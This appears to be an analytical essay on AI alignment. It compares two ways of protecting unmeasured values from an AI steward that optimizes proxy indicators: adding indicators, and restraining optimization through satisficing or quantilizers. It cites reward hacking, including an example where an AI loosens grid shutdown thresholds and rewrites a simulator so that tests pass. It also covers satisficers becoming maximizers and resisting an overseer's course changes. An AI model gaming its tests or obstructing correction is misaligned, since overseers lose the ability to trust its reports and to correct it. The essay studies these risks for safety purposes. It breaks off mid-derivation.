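# Limiting how hard an AI steward optimizes, or adding indicators: which better protects unmeasured values

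## An AI steward judged by indicators, and two responses when the indicators fail

An AI steward is an AI system that manages a society's affairs on people's behalf, for example by allocating budgets, running clinics and bus lines, and issuing permits. People usually judge how well it does this by indicators, which are measured quantities such as average income. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have long warned that optimizing hard for an indicator can raise it while damaging things it doesn't measure. One response is to add indicators to cover more of what people value, and the other is to limit how hard the system optimizes.

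Suppose a regional assembly puts an AI steward in charge of public services and judges it each year on average income, life expectancy and surveyed satisfaction. Nobody measures how well neighbours know each other, or how much say a village has over its own school. The steward finds it can raise all three figures by closing small clinics and village schools and drawing residents into towns, where services cost less per head. After ten years, people are richer, live longer and say they are content, but they hardly know their neighbours and decide very little locally. The satisfaction figures may reflect some of that loss, but newcomers who never knew the old arrangement can't compare it with the new one.

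The steward is hypothetical, but parts of it exist. In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates set out to run half of its government sectors and operations on agentic AI (systems that carry out many-step tasks on their own) within two years. In *UAE to deploy agentic AI across 50% of government sectors*, Mondal quotes the prime minister as expecting AI to act "without human intervention" and to evaluate results. Gokulan (2026) reports in *UAE's next AI leap* that the strategy the cabinet approved that November sets targets of cutting the time government operations take by at least 50 per cent and improving the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90 per cent. Abu Dhabi's service platform already uses AI to process 95 per cent of requests, according to WAM's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026), which also lists human oversight "where required"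 among the essential elements. Most of this is licence renewals and bill payments, which is much narrower work than governing a region.

### Proxies and proxy failure

A proxy is the indicator, or combination of indicators, that a system optimizes in place of what people value. True value typically rises with the proxy at first, but past some point, raising the proxy further reduces true value. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, calls this proxy failure.

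Neth's smallest example has two goods, x and y, which can stand for income and neighbourhood ties. People value their sum. Resources are limited, so 2^x + 2^y cannot exceed 20, and each additional unit of either good takes twice the resources of the one before. Suppose a region starts with 3 of each, for a total value of 6, and its steward's proxy counts only income. If the steward uses up idle resources first, income rises to 3.58 while ties stay at 3, and total value reaches 6.58, close to the maximum of 6.64. After that, income can rise only if ties fall. When income reaches 4, ties have fallen to 2 and total value is back to 6. Gaining the last 0.25 of income uses up all the remaining ties, so the steward ends with 4.25 income, no ties and a total value of 4.25. (The endpoints are Neth's; the steps between follow from his formula.) The last and smallest gain in income causes most of the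 loss in total value, which is a large part of the appeal of stopping short.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which a proxy that worked at first can stop working. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target.

- Regressional: picking the option with the highest score also picks out measurement error. The district with the best satisfaction figures is partly a well-run district and partly one where the survey caught people on a good day.
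- Extremal: optimization pushes the world into states unlike those in which anyone saw the proxy and the goal move together. Higher incomes may go with lively neighbourhoods across the range the region has known, and stop doing so at levels that require everyone to move for work.
- Causal: the intervention changes the measure, or something upstream of it, in a way that breaks its link to the goal. A teacher who drills test technique raises scores without adding much learning.
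- Adversarial: other agents with goals of their own respond to the measure. The standard story, possibly apocryphal, is of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

Some of these mechanisms are more dangerous than others. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that if the proxy's only flaw is well-behaved noise, true value keeps rising with the proxy, though by less than the proxy does. They attribute the eventual decline in their own experiments mainly to the extremal mechanism, which they link to proxies that fail to depend on relevant features. This is exactly the steward's problem. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), the mechanisms tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimization, with regressional first, then causal, extremal and finally adversarial. If that rough ordering holds, a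 steward that optimizes weakly will mostly face the milder mechanisms.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), whether strong optimization helps or harms depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors compared with how often very large real gains are available. Optimization stays useful where real gains dominate, but becomes useless and then harmful as large errors become more common. An assembly that has just appointed a steward will rarely know which case it is in.

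### What a proxy can miss

The region's proxy omits neighbourhood ties. Neth distinguishes this from a proxy that includes the right values but weights them wrongly, such as one that treats a year of life as worth a trivial rise in income. He also describes proxies that track something correlated with the value instead of the value itself, as would happen if the assembly counted registered clubs instead of friendships. His formal results mostly concern omission. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) follows his suggestion to also study proxies that are sensitive to every value but simpler in form than the true objective.

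*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) illustrates this distinction with AI agents trained by trial and error on nine deliberately faulty rewards. One agent set social-distancing rules in a simulated epidemic based on data from Austin, Texas. Its reward covered public health and the economy but ignored political cost. Larger models imposed restrictions earlier, before the public saw signs of infection. They scored very well because both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions stayed low, but the political cost grew. In the paper's summary of all nine cases, true reward dropped under one of the four proxies that only misweighted the right values, and under four of the five that measured a different quantity or only part of the relevant domain. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that getting the weights slightly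 wrong is the less harmful error.

A further distinction matters more for choosing between the two responses. Some unmeasured values are known but hard to measure. Anyone in the region could name neighbourhood ties, for example, and a statistician with enough time could find some way to survey them. To explain why such values stay out of the proxy, *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* points to limited time and resources, and to long-term outcomes that nobody can know when the score is due. Data that are easy to collect also crowd out data that matter. *Building less-flawed metrics* gives the example of self-reported diets in nutrition research, which are cheap to gather but inaccurate.

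Other values go unmeasured because nobody has thought of them. Suppose people in the region settle small quarrels while queuing at the municipal counter, and the steward then moves every service online. No list of what the region values would have included the queue. People would realize that it had helped them settle quarrels only years after it was gone, if at all.

Legal and economic writing on contracts has a similar division. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the reward given to an AI system to an incomplete contract, which does not specify the intended behaviour in every contingency. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) explains that contracts stay incomplete partly because some states of the world are unobservable or unverifiable and partly because there are far too many possible states to write down. Better instruments help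 with states that people can name but cannot yet verify, but not with states that nobody listed. A new indicator can therefore protect neighbourhood ties in principle, while the queue can survive only if the steward leaves things roughly as they were.

### Widening measurement and restraining the optimizer

Widening measurement means adding indicators to the proxy so that it covers more of what people value. Governments are now attempting something similar. Gross domestic product (GDP), a measure of economic activity, gradually came to stand in for well-being in general. *Counting What Counts* (2026), by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, proposes 31 indicators to use alongside it, close to half of them taken from the existing Sustainable Development Goals. They cover health, income, social cohesion, subjective well-being and the quality of institutions. The United Nations (2026)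 justified the proposal at the launch by pointing out that an economy can grow even as safety or environmental quality deteriorates sharply.

A steward scored on that dashboard would lose points for weakening neighbourhood ties, provided the cohesion indicator picks them up. The group concedes that measurement is weakest in some frontier areas. Because a detailed dashboard does not always suit high-level decisions, it also recommends developing a handful of headline indicators, a step back toward a short list. The dashboard is meant to inform governments, and its 31 indicators might stop tracking what they are meant to measure if a powerful AI optimized for them. Neth's simpler objection is that a set of proxies can still miss whatever people cannot measure.

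The alternative is a family of restraints that leave the proxy as it is.

- Satisficing means accepting any option that reaches a set threshold instead of seeking the best one. Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015), in *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, describe it as allowing less risky decisions under uncertainty.
- A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of the options that ordinary conduct would produce, ranked by the proxy.
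- Regularization subtracts a penalty from the score for moving away from a baseline, the reference behaviour, which might be the conduct of ordinary officials or of an earlier model.
- Early stopping halts the optimization before it has run its course, ideally at the point where true value turns down.

All of these depend on the assumption that harmful ways of raising the score take more search to find than useful ones. *Embedded Agency* illustrates this for quantilizers with a large heap of apples, one of them rotten. A random pick is very likely safe, while an optimizer with the wrong criterion might pick the rotten one. Satisficing also leaves room for other goals. *On Satisficing in Quantitative Games* (2021) gives the example of a plan that fails at other tasks because it uses the least possible battery.

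Early stopping demands more of the overseers. Neth discusses it as "chill optimization", which means pursuing the best available proxy, stopping when things get worse, then building a better proxy and starting again. Somebody has to know that things are getting worse, even though the harm may arrive late or have an unrelated cause. Overseers might get warning from a different use of measurement, a held-back indicator that they watch but never include in the system's reward.

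*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that limiting how much an agent optimizes restricts all of its planning, including the useful parts. It predicts a significant loss of performance and does not expect the added safety to justify that loss.

### Measuring how hard a system optimizes

Optimization strength is how far a system's choices depart from ordinary behaviour in pursuit of the highest proxy score. To limit it, designers need a way to measure it. The simplest measure is the number of candidates searched. The steward drafts n plans as an ordinary official would and carries out the one that scores best. Another measure is the amount of training. Pan and colleagues use a broader notion, the range of policies an agent can effectively search, which grows with model size, training steps, finer control over actions and better observations.

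The third common measure is KL divergence, which says how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a system that takes action a with probability p(a), where the baseline takes it with probability b(a), it is

KL = Σ p(a) · ln( p(a) / b(a) ),

summed over all actions. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

If ordinary officials keep an underused village clinic open nine times in ten and close it once in ten, a steward that does the same has a KL divergence of zero. If it closes half of such clinics, the divergence is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1), or −0.29 + 0.80, about 0.51 nats. If it closes all of them, the divergence is ln(1/0.1), about 2.3 nats. Always doing something that officials do one time in a thousand gives 6.9 nats, and doing something they never do makes the divergence infinite. A KL penalty is therefore small when the steward does more of what officials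 already do, and large when it does things they rarely or never do.

Searching among candidates can be measured in the same unit. Gao and colleagues use the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n for the divergence from taking the best of n. The best of two gives 0.19 nats, the best of 1,000 about 6, and the best of 60,000 about 10, so going from 1,000 to 60,000 candidates takes sixty times as much search but adds only about four nats.

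KL is a convenient but imperfect measure. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself step by step to earn more reward, used far more KL than best-of-n selection for a comparable effect, and they advise against using KL to compare methods. They also warn that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL. KL measures only how unusual the steward's decision is, so it doesn't account for the decision's effects. For example, closing half the clinics adds 0.51 nats per decision whether or not a waiting room was the last place where the village met.

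### What each response has to show

Comparing the two responses requires looking at how each affects the unmeasured value and total value, and how much benefit each forgoes. If we compared them only on the unmeasured value, the choice would be trivial, because a steward that did nothing would not damage any neighbourhoods.

Neth measures the loss of total value in two ways. Ideal proxy loss is the value of the best attainable state minus the value of the state that maximizing the proxy produces. Actual proxy loss uses the status quo in place of the best attainable state. In the two-good example, the ideal loss is about 2.4 wherever the region starts. The actual loss is 1.75 for the region that started at 3 and 3. A poorer region that started at 2 and 2, for a total value of 4, would gain 0.25 under the same steward, even though it would lose all its ties. People in that region could reasonably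 disagree about whether the steward had failed them.

Restraint can forgo a large benefit. In the poorer region, a restraint tight enough to freeze income and ties at 2 each would protect ties completely, but it would give up two points of income that idle resources could have produced without reducing ties. A looser restraint that stopped the steward when income reached 4 would gain those points and still leave ties at 2. In the region at 3 and 3, stopping when idle resources run out leaves ties at 3 and total value at 6.58, but forgoes 0.67 points of income that the unrestrained steward would have added. An indicator that measured ties perfectly and gave them the right weight would do slightly better, at 6.64, because income and ties are the only two goods in this example. If there is a third good that nobody has listed, a steward that maximizes the widened proxy will, in Neth's model,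 drive that good to its minimum, as it did with ties.

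## What theorems say about adding indicators

Neth takes the idea that a steward drives an unlisted good to its minimum from a model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). The model is simple enough to work out how adding an indicator affects the good it measures and the goods still unlisted.

### The model and its first theorem

People in the model care about L attributes of the world, such as income, health and neighbourhood ties, and always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, and increasing any attribute uses more of them. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest level it can reach. Designers give an AI system a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes and rises with each of those J. The system then changes the world step by step, by any route within the resource limit, until the proxy is as high as it can go. The omitted attributes affect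 the system only by using resources that could go to the measured ones.

By Theorem 1, if this process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor there. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the steward has finished and neighbourhood ties are still above their floor. It could free some money by letting ties fall slightly, perhaps by closing a community hall one evening a week. The proxy includes income but not ties, so spending that money on something that raises income would increase the score, which contradicts the assumption that the steward had finished. The same argument applies to every omitted attribute.

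This proof holds for any number of indicators. A steward with 300 would make the same trade as a steward with three, as long as something people value competes for resources and is missing from the list. It doesn't matter why it's missing. Neighbourhood ties, which people can name but struggle to measure, fall to their minimum, and so does prompt service at the municipal counter, which nobody thought to list.

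### Four values and up to four indicators

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of these four quantities, whose squares can sum to at most 100. Total value eventually falls below where it started, whichever two of the four the designers put in the proxy.

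The same arithmetic applies to the region, where the four values are income, health, neighbourhood ties and local say, each with a floor of 0. They start at 4, 4, 5 and 5, for a total of 18. Their squares sum to 82, so some resources are idle. The table shows where the values end up when a steward fully optimizes the sum of those it measures.

| Indicators in the proxy | Income | Health | Ties | Local say | Total |
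|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, no steward | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 18 |
| Income | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Income, health | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| Income, health, ties | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 0 | 17.3 |
| All four | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Each new indicator raises the value it measures above 0 and increases the total, but values without indicators stay at 0. The region ends up worse off than it started under every proxy except the complete one, including the proxy with three of the four indicators.

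The share of values a steward must measure to leave people better off depends on how well off they were before. In this example, a steward that measures k out of N equally important values achieves a share √(k/N) of the best attainable total. The region started at 90 per cent of the best total, so the steward would have to measure more than 81 per cent of what people value to improve on that. If the region had started at half the best total, more than 25 per cent would be enough. If people cared equally about 100 things and the steward optimized the 31 indicators that the UN expert group proposed, it would reach 56 per cent of the best total and leave 69 things at zero. Real values differ in importance and are harder to separate, and these percentages would change with the shape of the resource limit.

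Now suppose the steward has only the income and health indicators, but overseers can stop it at any point. Suppose also that it uses idle resources first, then takes equally from ties and local say. The idle resources raise income and health from 4 to 5 each while ties and local say stay at 5, so the total peaks at 20. When income and health reach 6, ties and local say are down to about 3.7 each and the total is 19.5. When income and health reach about 6.7, the unmeasured values are down to about 2.3 each and the total is back to its starting value of 18. The last step, from 7 to 7.1, takes the unmeasured values from 1 to 0 and the total from 16 to 14.1.

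By the time the total falls back to 18, the steward has made 87 per cent of the progress it will ever make on its proxy. Overseers who stop it before that point leave the region better off than it was at the start, without having to measure ties or local say. Stopping at the peak does as well as optimizing the complete four-indicator proxy, but only because ties and local say started at their ideal level of 5. If income and health had started at 5 and the two unmeasured values at 4, the peak would be 19.7.

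Adding a third indicator reduces the damage to the total but makes the loss of the remaining unmeasured value harder to notice. Suppose the steward also measures ties and, after using idle resources, takes only from local say. The total then returns to 18 only when local say has dropped from 5 to about 0.7. An overseer who waits until people are worse off overall would therefore step in only after 86 per cent of local say had gone. With two indicators, the same overseer would step in while both unmeasured values were still at 2.3.

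These early-stopping figures depend on the assumed route. Theorem 1 covers only the end point, so a steward could in principle wreck neighbourhood ties on its first day for a trivial gain in income. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if overseers must plan for such a route, the only safe choice is to switch the system off immediately. They get better results by assuming that the system never destroys resources without using them, which seems reasonable for a competent steward. They also find that people can gain if the system holds omitted attributes constant or if people keep revising the proxy.

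### When the omitted values matter enough

Letting an omitted value fall to its floor can be worthwhile overall if the value is minor and the gain elsewhere is large. Theorem 2 identifies when full optimization is certain to be very bad. If a condition called compactness holds, then for any incomplete proxy, any omitted attribute and any level of total value, however low, there is a floor for that attribute low enough that full optimization brings total value to that level or below. Without compactness, this guarantee fails for at least one incomplete proxy.

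Compactness means, roughly, that nobody can push the world without limit in any direction and keep it both feasible and good. Continually raising one attribute eventually exhausts the resources, and continually lowering another to free up more eventually makes the world worse than the chosen level. Compactness tends to hold when each additional unit of a good is worth less than the one before or takes more resources to produce.

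Neth's two-good example shows why the floor matters. With a floor of zero, the steward ended with 4.25 income and no ties. If ties can instead fall to −10, representing open hostility between neighbours, the steward ends with 4.32 income and −10 ties, for a total of about −5.7. It gives up ten units of ties for 0.07 units of income, and a lower floor would make the outcome worse.

Neth raises two objections to Theorem 2. The first is that the theorem guarantees harm only if the floor is low enough, and actual floors may be higher, as they were in the poorer region that came out ahead despite losing all its ties. The second is that the theorem's compactness assumption rules out any view on which there is a limit to how bad things can get. If there is a worst possible level, every feasible state is at least that good, including states with arbitrarily negative ties, so the set of feasible states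 that are at least that good is unbounded and therefore not compact. Yet proxy failure can still happen on such a view. If we pass the sum of income and ties through an S-shaped curve that flattens out at both ends, the ranking of outcomes stays the same and the steward still chooses the same extreme state.

He therefore replaces compactness with two conditions that concern the omitted values more directly.

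- Minimal Balance: in every state that is best by people's actual values, at least one omitted attribute is above its floor. Given Theorem 1, it follows that maximizing the proxy never produces the best state.
- Actual Balance: some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and every affordable state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. It follows that maximizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing.

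Both conditions depend less on the numbers assigned to states than compactness does. For Minimal Balance, it's enough that some states are best, and for Actual Balance, it's enough that people can rank today's world against the alternatives. Compactness depends on more than the ranking, because the S-shaped curve preserves the ranking but makes compactness fail.

In the four-value region, the best total with any one value at 0 is 17.3. The region starts at 18, so Actual Balance holds whichever value the proxy omits. If it had started at 17, a steward with three indicators would leave people better off by 0.3 even though they had lost all say over local matters. Whether Actual Balance holds is therefore an empirical question that depends on how much people already have and how much they would miss the omitted value.

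Actual Balance is plausible for neighbourhood ties but much less so for the queue at the municipal counter, since a large enough improvement in health would surely make up for losing one place to settle quarrels. But a region probably has thousands of such small unlisted things, and full optimization reduces all of them to their minimums at once. Losing them all could easily outweigh the gains, even if losing any one of them wouldn't. Neth compares this idea to Chesterton's fence, the principle that we shouldn't remove something before we know why it's there.

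Like the original theorems, his conditions apply only in the long run, so an assembly cannot use them to predict whether the trouble will start in the steward's second year or its two-hundredth.

### A steward that partly shares people's values

The steward in these theorems doesn't care about what it doesn't measure. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, study a system that cares somewhat, because it has partly absorbed its designers' objective. A number λ between 0 and 1 is how much the evaluation drives the system's behaviour, and the designers' objective drives the rest. The system therefore gives unmeasured values only (1 − λ) times their true weight, while the reward adds an incentive to pursue measured ones. They prove that the system puts less effort into unmeasured values than would be ideal, though not necessarily zero.

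The four-value region fits their model if each value grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. Suppose again that the steward measures only income and health, and rewards them at their true weights. With λ at 0.5, it ends with 6.3 each for income and health and 3.2 each for ties and local say. The total of 19 is better than at the start, although both unmeasured values have lost more than a third. With λ at 0.9, the unmeasured values fall to 0.7 each and the total to 15.5. The region ends worse off than it started once λ passes about 0.65. A steward that has absorbed a moderate share of people's values could therefore optimize fully without leaving people worse off overall, and that share might include values nobody listed. Wang and Huang propose estimating λ by comparing how a system behaves when it is under evaluation and when it isn't.

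A more pessimistic result concerns keeping the list of indicators up to date. It assumes that each tool an AI system can use adds at least one dimension of quality, and that a fixed fraction of the pairs of tools each add another, because two tools that work well separately can still combine badly. The number of dimensions therefore grows at least as fast as the square of the number of tools. If the evaluation budget grows more slowly than that, the share of dimensions it covers falls toward zero.

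If every pair of tools matters, a steward with 10 tools has 55 dimensions to get right, and a steward with 100 tools has 5,050. A budget of five indicators per tool would cover 91 per cent of them in the first case and 10 per cent in the second. A steward that closes a clinic, retimes the buses and merges two schools creates this sort of interaction, since each change may be harmless until the other two happen. The argument is weaker where one indicator can register many interactions at once. Life expectancy would eventually reflect a bad combination of clinic closures and bus times even if nobody had listed it. Wang and Huang assume that covering each separate dimension takes a minimum amount of resources, which leaves little room for such broad measures.

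### A complete list with the wrong trade-offs

Suppose the assembly lists everything people value. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* considers a proxy that includes every attribute and rises with each of them, but trades them off at different rates than people would. The Pareto frontier is the set of states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. If the set of possible states is bounded, then for any point on that frontier, some such proxy has its highest score there. The worst outcome that maximizing a complete proxy can lead to is therefore as bad as the worst point on the frontier.

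In the four-value region, the worst point has 10 of one value and nothing of the other three, for a total of 10. At least one proxy that rewards all four values would lead the region to that point, doing as much harm as measuring income alone. The paper gives the example of an AI that runs a restaurant and optimizes for both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, with accurate data on each. Depending on how it trades one against the other, it may buy the cheapest ingredients and give up satisfaction completely to serve as many meals as possible.

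An assembly that adds an indicator but makes the more ordinary mistake of underweighting it may get hardly more protection than if it had left the indicator out. Suppose the steward measures all four values, but the assembly gives local say only a tenth of the weight it deserves. Full optimization then leaves local say at about 0.6 and the total at 17.9, slightly below its starting value.

Testing the proxy against people's judgments doesn't fully remove the risk. In another of the paper's models, an AI controls two switches at a railway junction, and one of the four combinations makes two trains collide. A proxy can agree exactly with human values on the three safe combinations and still rank the collision highest. The paper then considers worlds that vary continuously and tests that allow only small, rare disagreements. However strict the test, some proxy passes it and still has its highest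 score at the state people value least. The proof constructs this proxy by adding a spike to the true values at the worst state, thin enough for random sampling to miss almost every time.

The paper acknowledges that a proxy like this is not particularly natural. Its theorems show that such proxies exist, but not how likely anyone is to end up with one. A complete proxy also has an advantage over an incomplete one because it at least brings the region to the Pareto frontier, where the steward wastes nothing that people value.

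### How much information a safe proxy needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, look at the size of the task instead of the list of attributes. They ask how many bits of information about people's true preferences a proxy must contain before a highly capable agent can maximize it safely. Their Theorem 1 gives a lower bound:

bits ≥ (1/p) · KL(v, u)

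Here v is the lowest expected value that still counts as safe, and u is slightly above the value people could expect if a powerful agent pursued an arbitrary goal unrelated to theirs (the difference is half the standard deviation of that expected value). KL(v, u) is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities v and u. Each outcome has some chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the circumstances the agent might face, and p is the highest of these average chances.

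The KL term is large when nearly all possible outcomes are bad, because picking out a good one then takes more information. The proxy also has to rank roughly 1/p fallback outcomes correctly, because any one good outcome may turn out to be impossible.

Suppose v is 0.5, u is 0.001 and p is one in a billion. The KL term is then about 4 bits, and the bound is about 4 billion bits. A citizen who chooses between two plans reveals at most one bit about what people want, so the assembly would need at least 4 billion such choices. These inputs are only illustrative, and Marklund and colleagues consider far larger numbers. In their example of an AI that writes and runs software for a company, describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the fallback list might have millions or billions of entries.

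The bound applies however designers supply information, whether through a long list of indicators or a reward model trained on human choices. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can fix any failure they've identified. In another example, an AI manages software for an energy grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. It loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and rewrites the simulator so that the tests still pass. Designers could fix these problems by adding an indicator for the thresholds and locking the simulator, but Marklund and colleagues worry that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. In the same model, an agent with suitably limited capability can improve on the starting point even when its proxy contains very little information.

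Theorem 1 assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, which is a very strong assumption. Under it, a steward that learned that people in one village wanted to keep their clinic would learn nothing about whether people in the next village would mind losing theirs. Actual preferences are much more regular than this, and both people and AI systems constantly rely on that regularity.

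Marklund and colleagues partly relax the assumption in a second theorem. They sort outcomes into groups whose members are equally good, and different groups are still independent. The bound keeps its form, but p becomes the chance of reaching any outcome in a group instead of one particular outcome. They argue that this may help very little, because p does not change if the agent's actions have deterministic results and the outcomes in each group are either all reachable or all unreachable.

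The result depends mostly on that last condition, which seems doubtful for broad groups of outcomes. For example, a capable steward could nearly always reach some outcome in which every village keeps some sort of clinic, even if most specific versions were impossible. With p close to 1, the bound in the example above drops from 4 billion bits to about 4. The theorem is a serious warning about preferences that are full of unrelated exceptions, but a much weaker one about preferences that people can describe in general terms. Nobody has measured which kind is more common in public affairs.

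### When an added indicator protects something it doesn't measure

The proof of Theorem 1 requires that the steward can lower an omitted value and use the freed resources to raise a measured one. It can't do this if the two values can only rise and fall together. Suppose that in the four-value region, local say always equals ties, perhaps because people run local affairs through the same associations in which they meet. A steward that measures income, health and ties would then end with 6.3 each for income and health and 3.2 each for ties and local say, so local say would survive without an indicator. The total would be 19, compared with 17.3 when local say can fall on its own. Doubling the weight on ties, so that it counts for both values, would raise the total to 20.

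Much more often, two values go together only because nobody has had a reason to separate them. Neth points out that such correlations can vanish under optimization, and that Theorem 1 helps explain why. The steward gains by raising the measured value and letting the other drop. A strong correlation in past data is therefore poor evidence that an indicator will protect anything besides what it measures. The assembly would need some reason to think the steward *can't* separate the two.

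An indicator that protects an unmeasured value may stop protecting it once the two can be separated. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of growth and extinction risk from AI, applies Theorem 1 to an economy in which an AI maximizes one part of consumption and ignores another part that people need to survive, such as fresh water or breathable air. The AI sets the ignored part to its minimum. In one variant, separating the two parts requires a technology that doesn't exist yet, so people are safe until someone invents it. On a smaller scale, an indicator for attendance at school meetings in the region could also protect the conversations parents have afterwards, but only until the steward finds that online meetings get better attendance.

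Several indicators can also measure the same value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) finds that the effect of optimizing a proxy can depend heavily on how the proxy's error is related to the goal. It suggests that combining several proxies for one goal might help by averaging out their noise, but leaves this for future work. Three separate surveys of neighbourhood ties would probably be harder to game than one, but they would not protect local say if none of them covered it.

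One theoretical proposal, from Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's *Alignment via Generalization* (2026), could let many indicators protect values outside the list. It replaces the single proxy with a large collection of specific requirements, each with its own test situations and threshold for acceptable performance. Once a system meets a requirement, doing better on it brings no further credit. A self-driving car that already imitates human drivers well enough on empty roads can't make up for hitting rare hazards by imitating them more closely there. The thresholds also remove a premise of Theorem 1, that the proxy keeps rising with each measured value. A steward that only has to bring income and health to 5 has no reason to take anything from ties once it gets there, though it also has no reason to look after them.

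The designers train the system on some of the requirements and test it on new ones. If it also meets requirements it has never encountered, this is evidence that it has learned something more general than the training list. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua calculate how many new requirements a reliable test needs. They score each violation from 0 to 1, using the square of how far the system misses the threshold, and compare the average score on the training requirements with the average on the whole population of requirements. To estimate the difference to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence, their simplest method uses 3,506 new requirements with ten test cases each. With fewer than 36 new requirements, the formula gives no guarantee at that confidence. The UN dashboard has only 31 indicators, and a steward trained on them would have to be tested on others.

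The guarantee also holds only if the new requirements are independent random draws from the same population the designers care about. For values that people can name, an assembly could approximate this by asking thousands of residents to write down one thing the steward must not spoil, and keeping most of the answers out of training. Some residents might mention the queue, but if none do, it isn't in the population the test samples from, and a perfect result gives no assurance about it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua list as an open problem how to choose requirements that faithfully capture people's intentions.

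## What theorems say about optimizing less hard

The thresholds in Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's proposal are a form of satisficing, an idea the economist Herbert Simon developed in the 1950s. *The structure of the environment and the complexity of rational choice procedures* (Oliva and Zahn, 2018) describes two articles, from 1955 and 1956, in which Simon criticized economists for ignoring how people actually decide. People have limited memory and computing capacity, but their surroundings contain useful information, so a simple procedure can often achieve a complex goal.

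Simon proposed satisficing to explain human choice. The argument for using it as a safeguard is that a steward with a modest target doesn't need all the resources, so some remain for values its proxy doesn't measure.

### Satisficing

In Neth's two-good example, a steward that must bring income to 3.5 can leave the region up to 3.1 units of ties, while one that must reach the highest attainable income can leave none. A lower target therefore allows the region to keep more ties but doesn't ensure that it will, because an income of 3.5 with no ties also meets the target.

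A satisficer's choice among acceptable options depends on how it searches. Oliva and Zahn model a shopper on an online platform who filters a list of products by some attribute and buys the first one left. Filtering preserves the list's order, so the original order determines which of the remaining products the shopper buys. A steward that considers ordinary plans first will probably settle on an ordinary plan, but one that starts with the highest-scoring plans will do what a maximizer would.

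Oliva and Zahn also consider a platform that doesn't display an attribute the shopper cares about. The shopper can filter and sort by the others, then go down the list until an item is good enough on the missing one. An assembly could likewise have residents read through the steward's acceptable plans and choose the first that leaves their village recognizable. This might protect neighbourhood ties, since residents can judge a plan's effect on them. It would do little for the queue at the municipal counter, because nobody would think to check how a plan affects it.

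A more serious problem is that one acceptable option may be to start maximizing. Stuart Armstrong argued this about satisficers that can modify themselves in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), a post listed in GreaterWrong's *Satisficer* index. Suppose a steward has to reach a certain expected income, and working out a detailed plan is difficult. Turning itself into an income maximizer may be much easier, and a maximizer should achieve at least as much expected income as a satisficer would. The conversion therefore meets the target, and nothing in the target rules it out. Building a separate maximizer would work equally well.

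This argument shows that satisficing permits maximization, but not that it leads to it. A steward that already expects to meet its target by ordinary means has no particular reason to start maximizing. Designers can also cap the score, so that income above the target adds nothing to it. But a steward that maximizes a capped score can nearly always make success slightly more certain, for example by hoarding reserves, rechecking the accounts or making it harder for the assembly to change course. Maximizing the probability of reaching the target in this way could do as much damage as maximizing income.

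*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer, Heitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that aims to bring the expected totals of several metrics into a chosen set of values, the aspiration set, without maximizing anything. The set can have upper as well as lower limits. The assembly might ask for income growth of between 1 and 2 per cent and a gain in life expectancy of between one and three months. An upper limit on expected income rules out a conversion whose expected result exceeds it.

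Many courses of action usually fulfil the same aspiration, so the designers add safety criteria that favour the more conservative ones. Because the aspiration covers only the metrics, any protection for unmeasured values has to come from these criteria. To protect values that nobody has listed, the criteria would have to discourage unusual behaviour in general.

### The quantilizer bound

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer specifies how a system should choose among high-scoring options. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced her proposal in *New paper* (2015), which gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it accidentally causes a crash. The quantilizer limits such damage without anyone having to mention crashes.

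Let b(a) be the probability that the baseline, such as an ordinary official, takes action a. Let c(a) be the harm that action does to some value, where 0 means no harm and negative numbers aren't allowed. The quantilizer ranks actions by the proxy and keeps the best ones until their baseline probabilities add up to q. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to b(a). To make the probabilities add up to 1, it divides each by q. The probability Q(a) that the quantilizer takes an action is therefore b(a)/q if it kept that action and 0 if it didn't (an action on the borderline falls in between). In every case,

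Q(a) ≤ b(a)/q.

Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ b(a) · c(a).

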